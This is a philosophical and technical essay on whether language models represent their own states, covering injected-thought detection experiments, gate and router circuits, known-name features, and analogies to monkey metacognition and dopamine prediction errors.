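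But a sentence determines the activations it produces, so a label computed from those activations may be just as predictable from the sentence. If a sentence about loving the baby is labeled 1 and one about hating her is labeled 0, a model can learn to sort sentences by morality, as it would if a person had written the labels.

Singh and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The resulting direction is arbitrary, but it still gives every sentence a score, so a model that could read its activations along any direction would still predict the labels. Llama's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. In the second, they trained linear classifiers to predict the principal-component labels from the average of a sentence's token vectors before any layer had processed them. Given the same number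 of examples, these classifiers did at least as well as the model.

The shuffling result is not decisive by itself, because Ji-An and colleagues claim only that models can monitor some directions, and an arbitrary direction may not be one of them. But the classifiers show that the text alone is enough to predict even the directions that the model can predict. On the source test, the experiment therefore gives no reason to think that the model consulted its activations, although it may have.

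The same problem affects a second task, in which the model had to write a sentence that would produce activations with a given label. The models could do this, and again did best on the morality direction. But a model can succeed by imitating the example sentences with the desired label, which requires control over what it writes but not monitoring of its activations.

Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) used labels that are closer to the subject of metarepresentation, because they measure how strongly a model holds an answer. Their prompts contradicted facts that the model had stored, for example by citing an encyclopedia that attributes a Nissan car to Fiat. To measure the strength of each answer, they took the hidden state from every layer $l$ at every step $i$ of the model's reply, inserted it into a separate prompt in place of the "x" in "Sure, I will tell you about x", and checked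 whether the continuation mentioned the answer. For a reply $g$ and an answer $b$, the "belief dominance" is the share of hidden states for which it did:

$$BD(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{l}\psi(h_i^l, b)$$

Here $|g|$ is the number of steps, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\psi$ is 1 if the continuation mentions $b$ and 0 otherwise. The researchers sorted the values into three levels, showed the model 30 examples, and asked it to predict the level for new questions.

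Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the initial vectors of just two names, either the subject and the false answer or the true and the false answer. The classifiers never saw the rest of the prompt, so they had no indication that it contained a conflict. The table gives the share of levels that each method predicted correctly:

| | Llama 3 70B, true answer | Llama 3 70B, false answer | Gemma 3 27B, true answer | Gemma 3 27B, false answer |
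|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Classifier, true and false answer | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |

The classifiers trained on 450 questions, so the comparison with 30 examples is not quite fair to the models, but it does show that two names carry enough information to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on something as simple as how common the names are. That cue is also the hardest to separate from stored facts in the features for known names.

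Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also added the false answer's vector to the model's activations, and the model then predicted a higher level for that answer. This result doesn't require monitoring either. If the model estimates the level from the names, changing its representation of one of the names should change the estimate.

### Asking a model whether it notices an added vector

Lindsey's experiments on Claude avoid this problem, because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter intervenes. The experimenter tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations and will do so on half of the trials, then asks whether it detects a thought and, if so, what it is about. The injected vector for "bread" is the activations for a prompt about bread minus those for neutral prompts. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept in about 20% of the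 trials with an injection, and claimed to detect something in almost none of the trials without one.

The yes-or-no answer is more interesting than the naming of the concept, because steering towards "bread" could produce the word directly. But a "yes" could also have a trivial explanation, since steering might push a model towards "yes" whatever the question. Victor Godet found roughly this in a Mistral model, where steering increased the tendency to answer "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the question about injected thoughts.

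Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a study that Lindsey co-authored, tested whether one "yes" direction could explain detection in Gemma 3 27B. If it could, steering with a vector $v$ at strength $\alpha$ would push the answer towards "yes" in proportion to $\alpha\,(r \cdot v)$, where $r$ is that direction. Steering with $-v$ would push it equally far towards "no", so the two could never both lead to detection. The researchers paired concepts that the model often detected and steered with the difference between their vectors, once in each direction. The model reported a thought both times in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 3.2% for pairs of concepts that it seldom detected.

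The rule that prints a sentence whenever a vector is too long would pass this test too, since adding $v$ or $-v$ to a vector perpendicular to $v$ lengthens that vector by the same amount. But Macar and colleagues also ruled out the length of the concept vectors as an explanation of which concepts the model detects.

### Evidence carriers and gates

The study traced the model's answer through the network with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. The researchers injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. The model detected them in 39.0% of trials and never claimed to detect one in the control trials. The feed-forward part of layer 45 mattered most for detection. Replacing its output with its average from unsteered runs reduced the detection rate to 24.2%.

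That layer contains some of what Macar and colleagues call gate features, which promote the answer "No". A typical gate is most active without steering, and its activity falls as the steering vector gets stronger in either direction. When the researchers returned the top gates to their unsteered values during steered runs, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their steered values during unsteered runs, the model claimed to detect an injected thought up to 25.1% of the time. Features that promote "Yes" had almost no effect. The model therefore reports a thought mainly because the gates that promote "No" have been suppressed.

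What switches it off is a very large set of "evidence carriers" in the layers just after the injection. Each carrier becomes more active as the steering gets stronger in one particular direction, and suppresses the gates. A simplified formula for the activity of a gate is

$$g = \max\Big(0,\; b - \sum_i w_i \max(0,\, \alpha\, d_i \cdot v)\Big)$$

where $b$ is the gate's activity without steering, $d_i$ the direction that carrier $i$ responds to, and $w_i$ how strongly it suppresses the gate. Suppose $b$ is 10 and there are two carriers with a weight of 2, one along $v$ and the other along $-v$, all of length 1. Steering at strength 4 in either direction activates one of the carriers and lowers the gate from 10 to 2. This is how a network can respond to deviations in many directions without measuring length.

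Some carriers are specific to a subject, such as one for geological terms that responds when the concept is "granite". Others respond to interjections and informal transitions in text. Removing a few carriers had little effect, but removing all of them at full steering strength roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate.

This circuit resembles the one for unfamiliar names in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default until "known" features suppress it, and it raises the same question about what the features represent. In ordinary text, many of the gates respond to words before or inside a negative answer, so a gate's activity more plausibly represents answering "no" than the absence of an injected thought. If anything in this circuit represents an unusual state, it is the combined input to the gates from the carriers, which respond to things as different as geology and interjections.

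The circuit's origin matters for theories that base content on function. The version of Gemma without chat training claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of control trials and about 40% of injected ones, so it couldn't tell them apart. In OLMo 3.1 32B, which has a released copy from each stage of training, the ability appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse responses. Pairs from any single domain were enough to produce it. These pairs presumably contained no injected vectors, so the circuit can't have acquired the function of indicating them. If the circuit has a function on Dretske's account, that function probably has to do with when to answer "no".

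Chat training also seems to teach models to deny that they have thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction associated with refusals from Gemma and steered at half the usual strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false claims rose from 0% to 7.3%. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it lacks an internal signal.

### Detecting something without knowing what

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two much larger models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the injection layer, Qwen reported a thought in 3.6–53.9% of its coherent answers and Llama in 4.3–31.7%. Neither reported one in the few dozen control trials. Both named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9% of answers and Llama in at most 12.9%.

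Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other wrong guesses also tended to be concrete, common and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the model had partial access to the content of the injected state, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to the concept, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the mechanism detects that something is unusual without identifying what it is, and that the model makes up the concept it names. They compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's influential account of human introspection.

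To test whether detection and identification are separate, researchers replaced the model's earlier reply in the conversation with the concept word itself, for example "Bread." instead of "Ok." In Qwen, this raised correct identification by up to 17.7 points but detection by at most 11.4, and neither model claimed to detect a thought when none had been injected. Results from Gemma's circuits are also consistent with a separation. When Macar and colleagues reset the gates, detection fell by about three quarters, but a model forced to name a concept was still right 46.2% of the time, compared with 57.7% before.

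On the demanding notion of metarepresentation, a state must represent another state as having a certain content, and therefore must at least carry information about that content. Some evidence carriers do, but they all feed into the same gates, which pass on only whether to say "no". So nothing these studies found in the detection circuit is a metarepresentation in this sense.

The injected content can still affect detection. Gemma detected "trees" in 97% of trials and "monuments" in none. A detection signal can be stronger for some concepts without identifying them, just as a smoke alarm can be more sensitive to burning wood than to burning plastic without indicating which is on fire.

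### A prompt that makes the model dwell on a concept

An experiment with only steered and ordinary runs can't distinguish "someone altered my activations" from "something here is unusual", because both are true on the same trials. Singh and colleagues added a condition, which they call "gaslight", in which only the second is true. They left the activations alone and began the prompt with a long series of sentences such as "You are obsessed with X" and "Everything is about X".

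When the models could answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injected thought after these prompts. Gemma 3 27B reported one in 48.5% of gaslight trials and only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. But with only those two options, a model has no other way to report that something is odd. If the detector represents the model's state as unusual, these answers may be correct reports in the wrong words. They count against the claim that the detector represents tampering.

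The version with a third option, "prompt manipulation", is therefore more informative. Singh and colleagues tried two wordings, and models that had passed the two-option version failed with three. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B was near chance. The results for the other wording, in percent of answers, are more mixed than this summary suggests:

| What the experimenter did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Prompt manipulation" |
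|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| Injected a vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

The model answered "injected thought" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, so its answers contain some information about which had happened. But it was also more likely to answer "prompt manipulation" after an injection than after an actual prompt manipulation, and it missed most of the prompt manipulations. It seems to have detected that the injected runs were odd and then guessed between the two explanations. Singh and colleagues had chosen the layer and strength at which the model detected injections best, which should have helped it.

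They conclude only that success in the two-option experiment doesn't establish that models are aware of interventions, and they expect that models could learn to tell the two apart.

### Ten positions and two groups of attention heads

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task to meet these objections. The prompt lists ten words with the labels 0 to 9, or with letters or number words as labels. The experimenter adds a concept vector to the activations at one of the words, or at none, and the model has to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The added vector is

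$$\tilde h = h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\, v$$

where $v$ has length 1, so $\alpha$ is the length of the addition relative to the original activation. The experimenters read off only the first token of the answer, so the model can't draw on anything it has already written. A general push towards "yes" doesn't help either, because the model also has to find the right word among ten.

They chose the best layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts with the highest accuracy in a preliminary test. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words, in percent:

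| | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right position, after an injection | 54.5 | 44.3 | 66.0 |
| "None", without an injection | 89.4 | 62.8 | 87.8 |

Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. The accuracies are for concepts that had already done well, so they don't indicate how often these models would notice an arbitrary concept. Llama also often named a position when nothing had been injected. With shuffled digits as labels, it answered "none" in only 13% of those trials.

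Two controls address simpler explanations. When the experimenters wrote the concept word into the list instead of injecting its vector, the models found it in 1–11% of trials. In the second control, the experimenters used ordered digits as labels and injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. The models found the right position in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of trials, compared with 48–84% for concept vectors in the same setting. They named positions about as often as they did without any injection, so they seem not to have detected the random vectors.

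Zou and colleagues then searched the middle layers for sets of 32 attention heads that control whether the model names a position, which they called gate heads. Restoring these heads to their normal outputs during an injected run raised the share of "none" answers from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma. Transferring the heads' outputs from injected runs to ordinary ones made the models name positions much more often, for example raising the share of such trials from 12.2% to 62.6% in Gemma.

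One or two "router heads" in a later layer guide which position the model names. After an injection, they attend more strongly to the token just after the affected word. When the experimenters redirected this attention to a different word, Qwen named that word in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. They also replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models then named the router heads' position in about 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3–5%.

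### Does detecting an anomaly count as introspection?

Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can count as introspection. Under Lindsey's four criteria, which they adopt, detecting an internal change is introspection if the report depends on the change through an internal route and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. They argue that their experiments show the translation isn't direct. With the gate heads restored to their normal outputs, the models mostly answered "none" even when the router heads supplied a position, so something regulates whether the position information becomes an answer.

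This reply succeeds against the view that anomaly detection rules out introspection, since a monitor of one's own states would be useful partly because it detected anomalies. But the reply doesn't show that these models have such a monitor. A burglar alarm might sound only if a door sensor and a motion sensor both respond. The door sensor then has no direct route to the siren, because the motion sensor can block it, but neither sensor represents the other. Similarly, two groups of heads can jointly determine an answer without either group representing the state of the network. Zou and colleagues speak of a "functional metacognitive interpretation" and, like Lindsey, call their evidence for the fourth criterion indirect.

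They also take the failure of random directions as evidence against a generic anomaly detector, because such a detector should respond to any sufficiently large deviation. However, only the concepts had been selected for high accuracy. A fairer comparison would use either unselected concepts or the best of many random directions. An anomaly detector could also consist of many carriers, each with its own direction, and it might then miss most random vectors.

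The control with written words has a similar weakness. In the first few layers, the injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they were added to, whereas a written word produces no such excess. The models may therefore be responding to a concept that is far stronger than any word would make it. This would explain why neither an ordinary concept word nor a long random vector has the effect. Detecting this strength would also be interesting, because a higher-order representation could be about the strength of a first-order one.

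### An odd text or an odd state

The remaining question is whether the detector represents the model's state as unusual or treats that state as a sign of something else. Someone with a speck in their eye may report a fly in the room or a spot in their vision. The cause is in their eye either way, but only the second report is about their own vision. A language model's activations normally come from the text, so a component that reacts to "bread" activity where nothing about bread belongs could be a detector of misplaced words. In that case, steering would make it register a misplaced word that isn't in the text. The model's answer mentions an injected thought, but the prompt supplied that description.

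Lederman and Mahowald's control questions give the most direct evidence on whether a model's reports of injected thoughts depend on its own state. They asked Qwen, under the same kind of steering, whether the researcher had injected a thought into *another* model. For many injection layers, Qwen answered yes as often as when they asked about itself, so the effect of steering at those layers seems to have no particular connection to the model's own state. At other layers, it answered yes clearly more often about itself. Even there, at the strongest steering, it answered in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates stayed below the rate for its own injected thoughts, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that a real effect remains at these layers.

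In Macar and colleagues' experiments with Gemma, the model still detected injected thoughts when the conversation had the *user* report them, though at a reduced rate, and it made no false claims. The detector can evidently help produce reports by whichever character is speaking. This is compatible with metarepresentation, since a state can represent another state without representing it as one's own, but it counts against the stronger idea, close to Proust's self-directed theory of mind, that the model attributes the unusual state to itself.

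The signal does well on two of the five tests. It passes the source test by design. It does well on the separation test because experimenters can change whether a model reports something while largely preserving its ability to say what it is, or where it is.

The signal's generality is harder to assess, because it responds to many concepts and to opposite directions, but misses some concepts completely and apparently most random vectors. None of these studies tested whether a model detects ablation or patching, and Zou and colleagues list other kinds of internal perturbation as a question for later work. A detector of unusual states should respond to at least some of these.

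The evidence is thinnest for the use test. The signal's only known effects are on answers to a question about injections. When Macar and colleagues asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, it made fewer correct reports and more false ones. If the model used the signal as information about its own state, one would also expect it to discount the injected concept, for example by keeping bread out of an answer about Zurich. According to Zou and colleagues, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa found that even models trained to detect steering do not necessarily resist it.

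The result of the error test depends on what the detector is taken to represent. If it represents tampering, the gaslight prompts make it err, and the models' confusion between prompts and injections gives little support to this reading. If it represents that the model's state is unusual, the same answers are mostly correct. This second content could satisfy the lighter notion of metarepresentation, because what a "bread" state represents is what makes it out of place in a conversation. But most of the same results also fit a first-order content, that something in the text is out of place.

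Zou and colleagues' task could separate these two contents. An experimenter could inject a vector at one of the ten words, put an obviously out-of-place word at another, and adjust both until they disturb the gate heads equally. The experimenter would then ask the model which word doesn't belong in the list and which word's activations are unusual. If the model named the same position both times, the detector would probably not distinguish the text from the model's own state. If it named the written word for the first question and the injected one for the second, the network would have to contain information that distinguishes them. The next step would be to test whether any component uses that information for anything besides answering the experimenter.

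## The arguments for and against metarepresentation

Language models have features for unknown names, a state that marks a finished answer as doubtful, and a circuit that registers an injected vector. The effects of these signals make sense if the signals are about the model, but also if they are about a name, an answer or a text. Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to find out whether monkeys know that they are unsure, and the main argument on each side comes from research on animals.

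### Monkeys that skip hard trials

In a standard experiment, a macaque makes a judgment about what is on a screen, for example which of two lines is longer. A right choice earns a reward, and a wrong one leads to a short, boring time-out. The monkey can also pick a symbol that skips to the next trial. Most macaques skip more often as the lines become harder to tell apart. J. David Smith and colleagues took this as evidence that the monkeys are aware of their own uncertainty. People who do the same task behave much like the macaques and say they skipped because they felt unsure.

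Smith and colleagues thought the monkeys were responding either to learned cues in the stimulus or to their own uncertainty. The philosopher Peter Carruthers called this a false dichotomy in *Monitoring without metacognition* (2004). He argued that the monkeys could be thinking, not just reacting to cues, but thinking only about the world. He developed the argument in *Meta-cognition in animals* (2008), assuming only that beliefs and desires come in different strengths.

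A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a reward is worth 1, a time-out costs $c$, and skipping is worth 0. If the monkey's best answer seems right to degree $p$, answering is worth

$$p - (1 - p)\,c$$

which is above zero only if $p > c/(1+c)$. With a cost of 2, the monkey should answer when $p$ is above 2/3 and skip when it is below. This monkey has to be uncertain, but it doesn't have to represent that it is uncertain. The number $p$ is the strength of its belief about the lines, and no other state has to be about that belief.

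The calculation also fits a puzzling result with capuchins described in *Comparative Metacognition* (Carruthers and Williams, 2019). Capuchins used the skip symbol poorly, and researchers took this to separate primates with metacognition from those without it. Carruthers and Brendan Ritchie suggested instead that capuchins might be less sensitive to risk. If a time-out has a value of only −0.5 to a capuchin, it should answer whenever $p$ is above 1/3, and with two options even a blind guess is right half the time. In a later version with six options, where a blind guess succeeds less than 20% of the time, capuchins started to skip when it helped them.

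Carruthers treats searching in the same way. Monkeys that don't know which of two places holds food look before they choose. A person who did this would explain it by saying "I didn't know where it was", which expresses a thought about their own knowledge. But curiosity may be an attitude towards a question, such as "where is the food?", without involving the thought that one lacks an answer. This matters for the use test. If a language model searched a supplied document whenever a signal for missing knowledge was high, it might seem to use information about its own ignorance, but the signal could just mark the question as open.

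In the 2008 paper, Carruthers explained close calls by proposing a mechanism that holds an action back when two plans are nearly equal in strength and starts looking for more information. Critics objected that a mechanism that assesses the results of first-order thinking is metacognitive. Carruthers and Williams answer that a process can control another without being about it. Attention, for example, controls perception but is not generally considered metacognitive. The brain's salience system monitors percepts we aren't attending to, but it responds to whether the things perceived are relevant, which is a fact about those things and not about the percepts.

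This answer is convincing for attention but less so for the mechanism that compares plans, because a plan's strength is not a fact about the outside world. Whether the mechanism represents that strength or only responds to it depends on what gives a state its content, which the distinction between "above" and "about" doesn't settle.

Some direct evidence also comes from Nicholson and colleagues, who gave autistic and non-autistic adults a skipping task like the monkeys' and a similar task in which they rated their confidence. If both tasks relied on the same awareness of uncertainty, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the other, but the correlation was almost zero in both groups. The autistic adults skipped as well as the others but were worse at rating their confidence. People who were better at understanding other people's minds tended to rate their confidence better,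 but not to skip better. Carruthers and Williams conclude that skipping requires no metacognition, while rating one's confidence uses the abilities we use to understand others. They concede that skipping could involve a separate kind of metacognition but see little reason to think so.

The recognition features in Gemma 2 seem different in this respect. Steering them changed how often the model refused and, slightly, how it answered when asked whether it knew a player. So at least one internal signal affects both the model's behaviour and its statements about itself, a link that Nicholson and colleagues did not find in people.

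### The case against, premise by premise

Applied to language models, Carruthers's reasoning gives this argument:

1. A signal represents something about the model only if that reading explains something a first-order reading doesn't.
2. For each signal, a first-order reading explains the behaviour equally well. The signal could mean "this name is rare", "this answer does not fit" or "this pattern is unusual".
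3. So none of the signals is a metarepresentation.

Premise 1 combines a preference for simple explanations with Ramsey's demand that calling something a representation should explain something. The preference makes sense for monkeys, because an animal needs a further capacity to think about its own beliefs. But the first-order and metarepresentational readings of the known-name feature describe the same direction in the activations, with the same inputs and effects, so neither needs more machinery. Simplicity favours the first-order reading only if a metarepresentation has to represent a state as true or false, since that would require extra structure.

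Premise 1, applied strictly, also rules out too much. "This name is rare" explains a refusal no better than "these tokens seldom occur together", and we could replace that in turn with a description of the vectors at those positions. Carruthers doesn't go this far. In his account the monkeys represent lines, rewards and time-outs, not just patterns of light on the retina. So he too needs a reason to say that a state represents something beyond the nearest cue. The usual reason is that the more distant content explains why the behaviour succeeds, and the case for metarepresentation relies on the same reason.

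Premise 2 is most convincing for the signal that forms after a completed answer. Kumaran and colleagues themselves describe this signal as an assessment of how well the answer fits the question. The first-order reading also explains more than the metarepresentational one here, because it correctly predicts that the signal will work on answers that another model wrote.

For the detection of injected vectors, premise 2 is also plausible. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs*, an essay on the injected-thought experiments, questions whether the detection of anomalous processing has to be about the model itself, since it could be part of the model's conception of the text's author. Models learn mostly by predicting what other people wrote, so when a train of thought takes an odd turn in training, the oddness is normally the author's. The essay also points out that several steps separate detecting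 an anomaly from forming a metarepresentation that the model can reason with. Qwen's answers fit the suspicion that the detection need not be about the model itself, since at many layers an injection made it just as likely to report a thought in another model as in itself.

Premise 2 is weakest for the known-name feature. How rare a name is, or how obscure a person is, doesn't depend on the model, but which facts are stored does. Suppose a model has facts about 50 of 60 famous people and 10 of 40 obscure ones, and its feature matches its stored facts exactly. If the feature means "this person is famous", it is wrong about 20 of the 100 names. If it means "this model has facts about this person", it is right about all of them. In that case the second-order reading would explain why the feature is active for some of the 100 names and not others, and the first-order reading would not.

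A sceptic could reply that the feature means "this name was rare in the training data", which also varies between models. But this is a claim about the model's history, and the proposed experiment with invented names would test it. Nobody yet knows how closely the feature follows a model's own facts once fame is held constant, so premise 2 is unproven here.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. If two readings explain the evidence equally well, we have no reason to choose the second-order one, but the signal could still be a metarepresentation. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the evidence is insufficient. They compare this to the debate about animals, where the behavioural evidence could be reinterpreted in first-order terms and progress required neural evidence as well.

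### Neurons that signal a wrong expectation

The opposing argument starts from dopamine neurons in the midbrain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded these neurons in monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of fruit juice about a second after a light or sound. When the juice came without the cue, the neurons fired more. When the cue came first, they fired more at the cue and did not respond to the juice. When the cue came but the juice didn't, their firing fell below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

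So the neurons don't signal juice. They signal how much more or less reward there is than the monkey expected, and a simple learning rule can use this difference. If $V$ is the expected reward for an action and $r$ the actual one, then

$$\delta = r - V, \qquad V^{\text{new}} = V + \eta\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the reward prediction error and $\eta$ sets how fast the expectation changes. If a monkey expects 4 drops of juice and gets 10, $\delta$ is 6. With $\eta = 0.5$ the expectation rises to 7, and the next 10 drops produce an error of 3.

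Shea argues that the error signal $\delta$ is a metarepresentation. He counts a state as one if its correctness condition concerns the *content* of another representation. For example, the remark that the price on a tag is lower than last week's is about the tag's content, but the remark that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer is not. The error signal qualifies because it is correct only if the expected reward differs from the actual reward by the amount it indicates. According to Shea, it also has imperative content, an instruction to raise or lower the expectation in proportion to that difference.

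To be useful, the signal has to follow the monkey's expectation itself, which counts against giving it a first-order content such as "more juice than this action usually gives". Suppose the action gives 10 drops every time, but the monkey is still learning and expects 4. The juice is then exactly as much as usual, so this content would make an error of 6 a mistake, yet 6 is the right value for correcting the expectation. A sceptic could try "more juice than the monkey has had on recent trials", which follows the expectation closely because recent trials produced it. But if a disturbance moved the stored expectation from 4 to 8, the useful error would be 2, although the monkey's history was the same.

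The prediction error therefore passes the test in Carruthers's argument, because the second-order reading explains why the signal is useful and the first-order readings do not. In *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, Pain and Mann (2024) use Millikan's theory to reach a similar result, that prediction errors represent the discrepancy between predictions and the states of affairs predicted.

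Someone might object that Shea's criterion makes metarepresentation too common. Pain and Mann write about the theory that the whole brain works by predicting its input and passing errors up from level to level. If that theory is right, Shea's criterion implies that brains are full of metarepresentations, even in animals that plainly don't think about their thoughts. Shea could accept this, because his criterion doesn't require an animal to have concepts of its own mental states. The objection works only against someone who uses "metarepresentation" to mean the ability to think about one's own thoughts.

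### The case for, premise by premise

An argument for the known-name feature can take over the structure of Shea's:

1. A signal represents the condition that it must track for its use to succeed.
2. The known-name signal is used to let the model answer questions about a name, and its absence to hold the model back.
3. This use succeeds only when this particular model has the facts.
4. So the signal represents that this model has the facts.
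5. Stored facts are representations, so the signal is a metarepresentation in the lighter sense.

The standard objection to premise 1 is the case of the kimu, because it seems wrong to say that their brain state represents the absence of predators. Pain and Mann quote a reply from *Representation in Cognitive Science*, where Shea questions why our intuitions about the content of such subpersonal states should be reliable. The reply is fair, since nobody has reliable intuitions about what a direction in a residual stream represents. But if intuitions don't count, we have to judge a theory of content by what it explains, which raises Carruthers's question again. The absence of predators explains why the brain state spread through the kimu population, but not why a kimu climbs a particular hill on a particular morning.

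Premise 2 assumes that the signal was useful enough for training to preserve it. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that pretraining creates little pressure for a model to examine its own states, because a model that predicts human-written text needs good models of humans more than a good model of itself. It also argues that assessing its own uncertainty could help a model in later training, but that this doesn't require anything as robust as introspection.

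This is a good argument against a general ability to introspect, but not against a narrow signal for missing facts. Suppose a model has to continue "Wilson Brown was born in", and 20 cities are equally likely as far as it can tell. If it puts 90% on one city and divides the rest among the others, its average loss is about 4.99. If it spreads its probability evenly, the loss is 3.00. If the model does have the birthplace stored, putting 90% on that city gives a loss of only 0.11, while an even spread still gives 3.00. So how much the model should commit to one city depends on what it has stored, even though the author of the text knew the answer. A signal that tracked whether the model had a fact stored would lower the loss long before anyone trained the model to refuse questions.

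A sceptic can reply that the model could achieve this without the signal, because the probabilities may be spread out anyway if no birthplace reaches the final position. The feature would then need some other use, and chat training provides one by connecting it to refusals. How developers choose the training examples partly determines whether that use depends on the model's own facts. If they train a model to decline the questions it got wrong, refusing succeeds when the model lacks the facts. If they instead use the same list of obscure questions for every model, refusing succeeds when the question is obscure, whether or not the model knows the answer, and the case that the feature represents something about the model is much weaker.

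Premise 3 is not quite right, because having facts about a person doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as Claude's mistake about Karpathy's paper showed. At most, the feature can track whether the model has enough facts about a name to answer correctly fairly often. This content is vaguer, but it is still about the model.

One could also try to restate the condition in premise 3 as first-order, such as "this answer is true". That works for the state after a completed answer but not for the known-name feature, which forms before the model has an answer. The argument for metarepresentation is therefore better for signals that come before an answer than for those that come after it, where the first-order reading is better.

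Step 5 holds only if facts in the weights count as representations before the model retrieves them. If they don't, the argument shows that the signal represents the model, but not that it is a metarepresentation.

### How good is the analogy with dopamine?

One important difference between the prediction error and the known-name feature is where the signal comes from. The prediction error is calculated by a subtraction that includes the expectation, so changing the expectation changes the signal. Nobody has shown that the known-name feature depends in this way on the facts the model recalls about a name. If it depends only on recognising the tokens, it is more like a label attached to the name during training than a comparison that includes the model's stored information.

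The second difference is in what the signal does. The system that receives a prediction error revises the expectation that the error is about, which is a large part of why the second-order reading explains so much. The unknown-entity feature also affects first-order processing, by reducing later heads' attention to the name. But this only makes the model retrieve less. It doesn't correct the stored information, which can't change while the model is running. The feature's effect on the attention heads would make just as much sense if it represented that the name belongs to nobody in particular as if it represented that the model has nothing stored about the name.

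A better analogue of the prediction error might be a signal for surprise, like the one that *From Simulation to Enaction* found to influence the entropy of the output. A model predicts each token before receiving it, so it could compare the prediction with the token. A surprise signal based on this comparison would be correct only if the prediction gave the token a low probability. That is a condition on the content of a representation, so the signal would meet Shea's criterion more easily than the known-name feature does. But a component could also register that a word is unusual in its context without using the model's actual prediction. An experimenter could distinguish these two cases by altering the activations behind the prediction, leaving the text unchanged, and checking whether the surprise signal changes accordingly.

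Shea's argument shows that simple signals can be metarepresentations, so a signal's simplicity is no reason to doubt that it is one. The argument doesn't show that the known-name feature is a metarepresentation, because we don't have the kind of evidence for it that makes the dopamine case convincing.

### Two contents at once

A signal might have both first-order and second-order content, though both arguments seem to assume that it has only one. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* imagines a creature that we train to call out when it sees red. It is hard to tell whether the creature is responding to the red apple or to the redness of its own experience. The essay suggests that there may be no clear distinction if some representations have both kinds of content, an idea it takes from Carruthers.

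Carruthers is the source of this idea, and he is also sceptical about metacognition in monkeys. The two views are compatible because, on his theory, a perceptual state gains its second content only if it is available to a system that can form thoughts about mental states. So the same percept could have two contents in a human and one in an animal that lacks such a system.

This suggests how to apply double content to language models. On a use-based theory, a signal can have more than one correct content, because each later process that reads it can give it a content of its own. When the attention heads read the unknown-entity feature, "unfamiliar name" is enough to explain what they do. When the feature contributes to a "no" in reply to "Are you sure you know the player?", the natural content is that the model doesn't know him.

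If a signal can have two contents, the argument against metarepresentation is incomplete. "Rare name" explains the behaviour of the attention heads, but a second content could explain something else. To show that this second content exists, we would need a process whose success depends on a fact about the model and not merely on the name. Answering "Are you sure you know the player?" looks like such a process, since whether "no" is correct depends on which model answers. However, steering had only a small effect on this answer, and a model could learn to say that it doesn't know people with unusual names without representing itself.

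### Part of a content

A signal can also be about a state without representing most of its details. The reward prediction error is 6 when the monkey expects 4 drops and gets 10, and also when it expects 94 and gets 100, so no later process could recover the expectation from the error alone. Similarly, a signal might mean that a model's answer is unreliable without representing whether the answer was "Switzerland" or "Austria". If this omission were a reason to deny that the signal is a metarepresentation, it would also be a reason to deny that the prediction error is one.

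Carruthers and Williams accept in principle that a thought could be about another thought without representing it as a thought. Similarly, someone who sees an unrecognised shape in a forest and thinks "That might be dangerous" may be thinking about a bear without representing it as a bear. But Carruthers and Williams insist that a thought about another thought must still represent that thought, just as the person is still thinking about the bear.

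The thought in the forest is about the bear because the person is looking at it. A signal that means "unreliable" also needs something to determine *which* state is unreliable. For prediction errors, the learning process does this by revising the expectation for the action the animal has just performed. In a language model, the position in the text could determine this. The known-name feature is in the residual stream at the name's last token, so an attention head that reads that position gets the signal together with the information about the name. The state at the newline after an answer is similarly linked to that answer.

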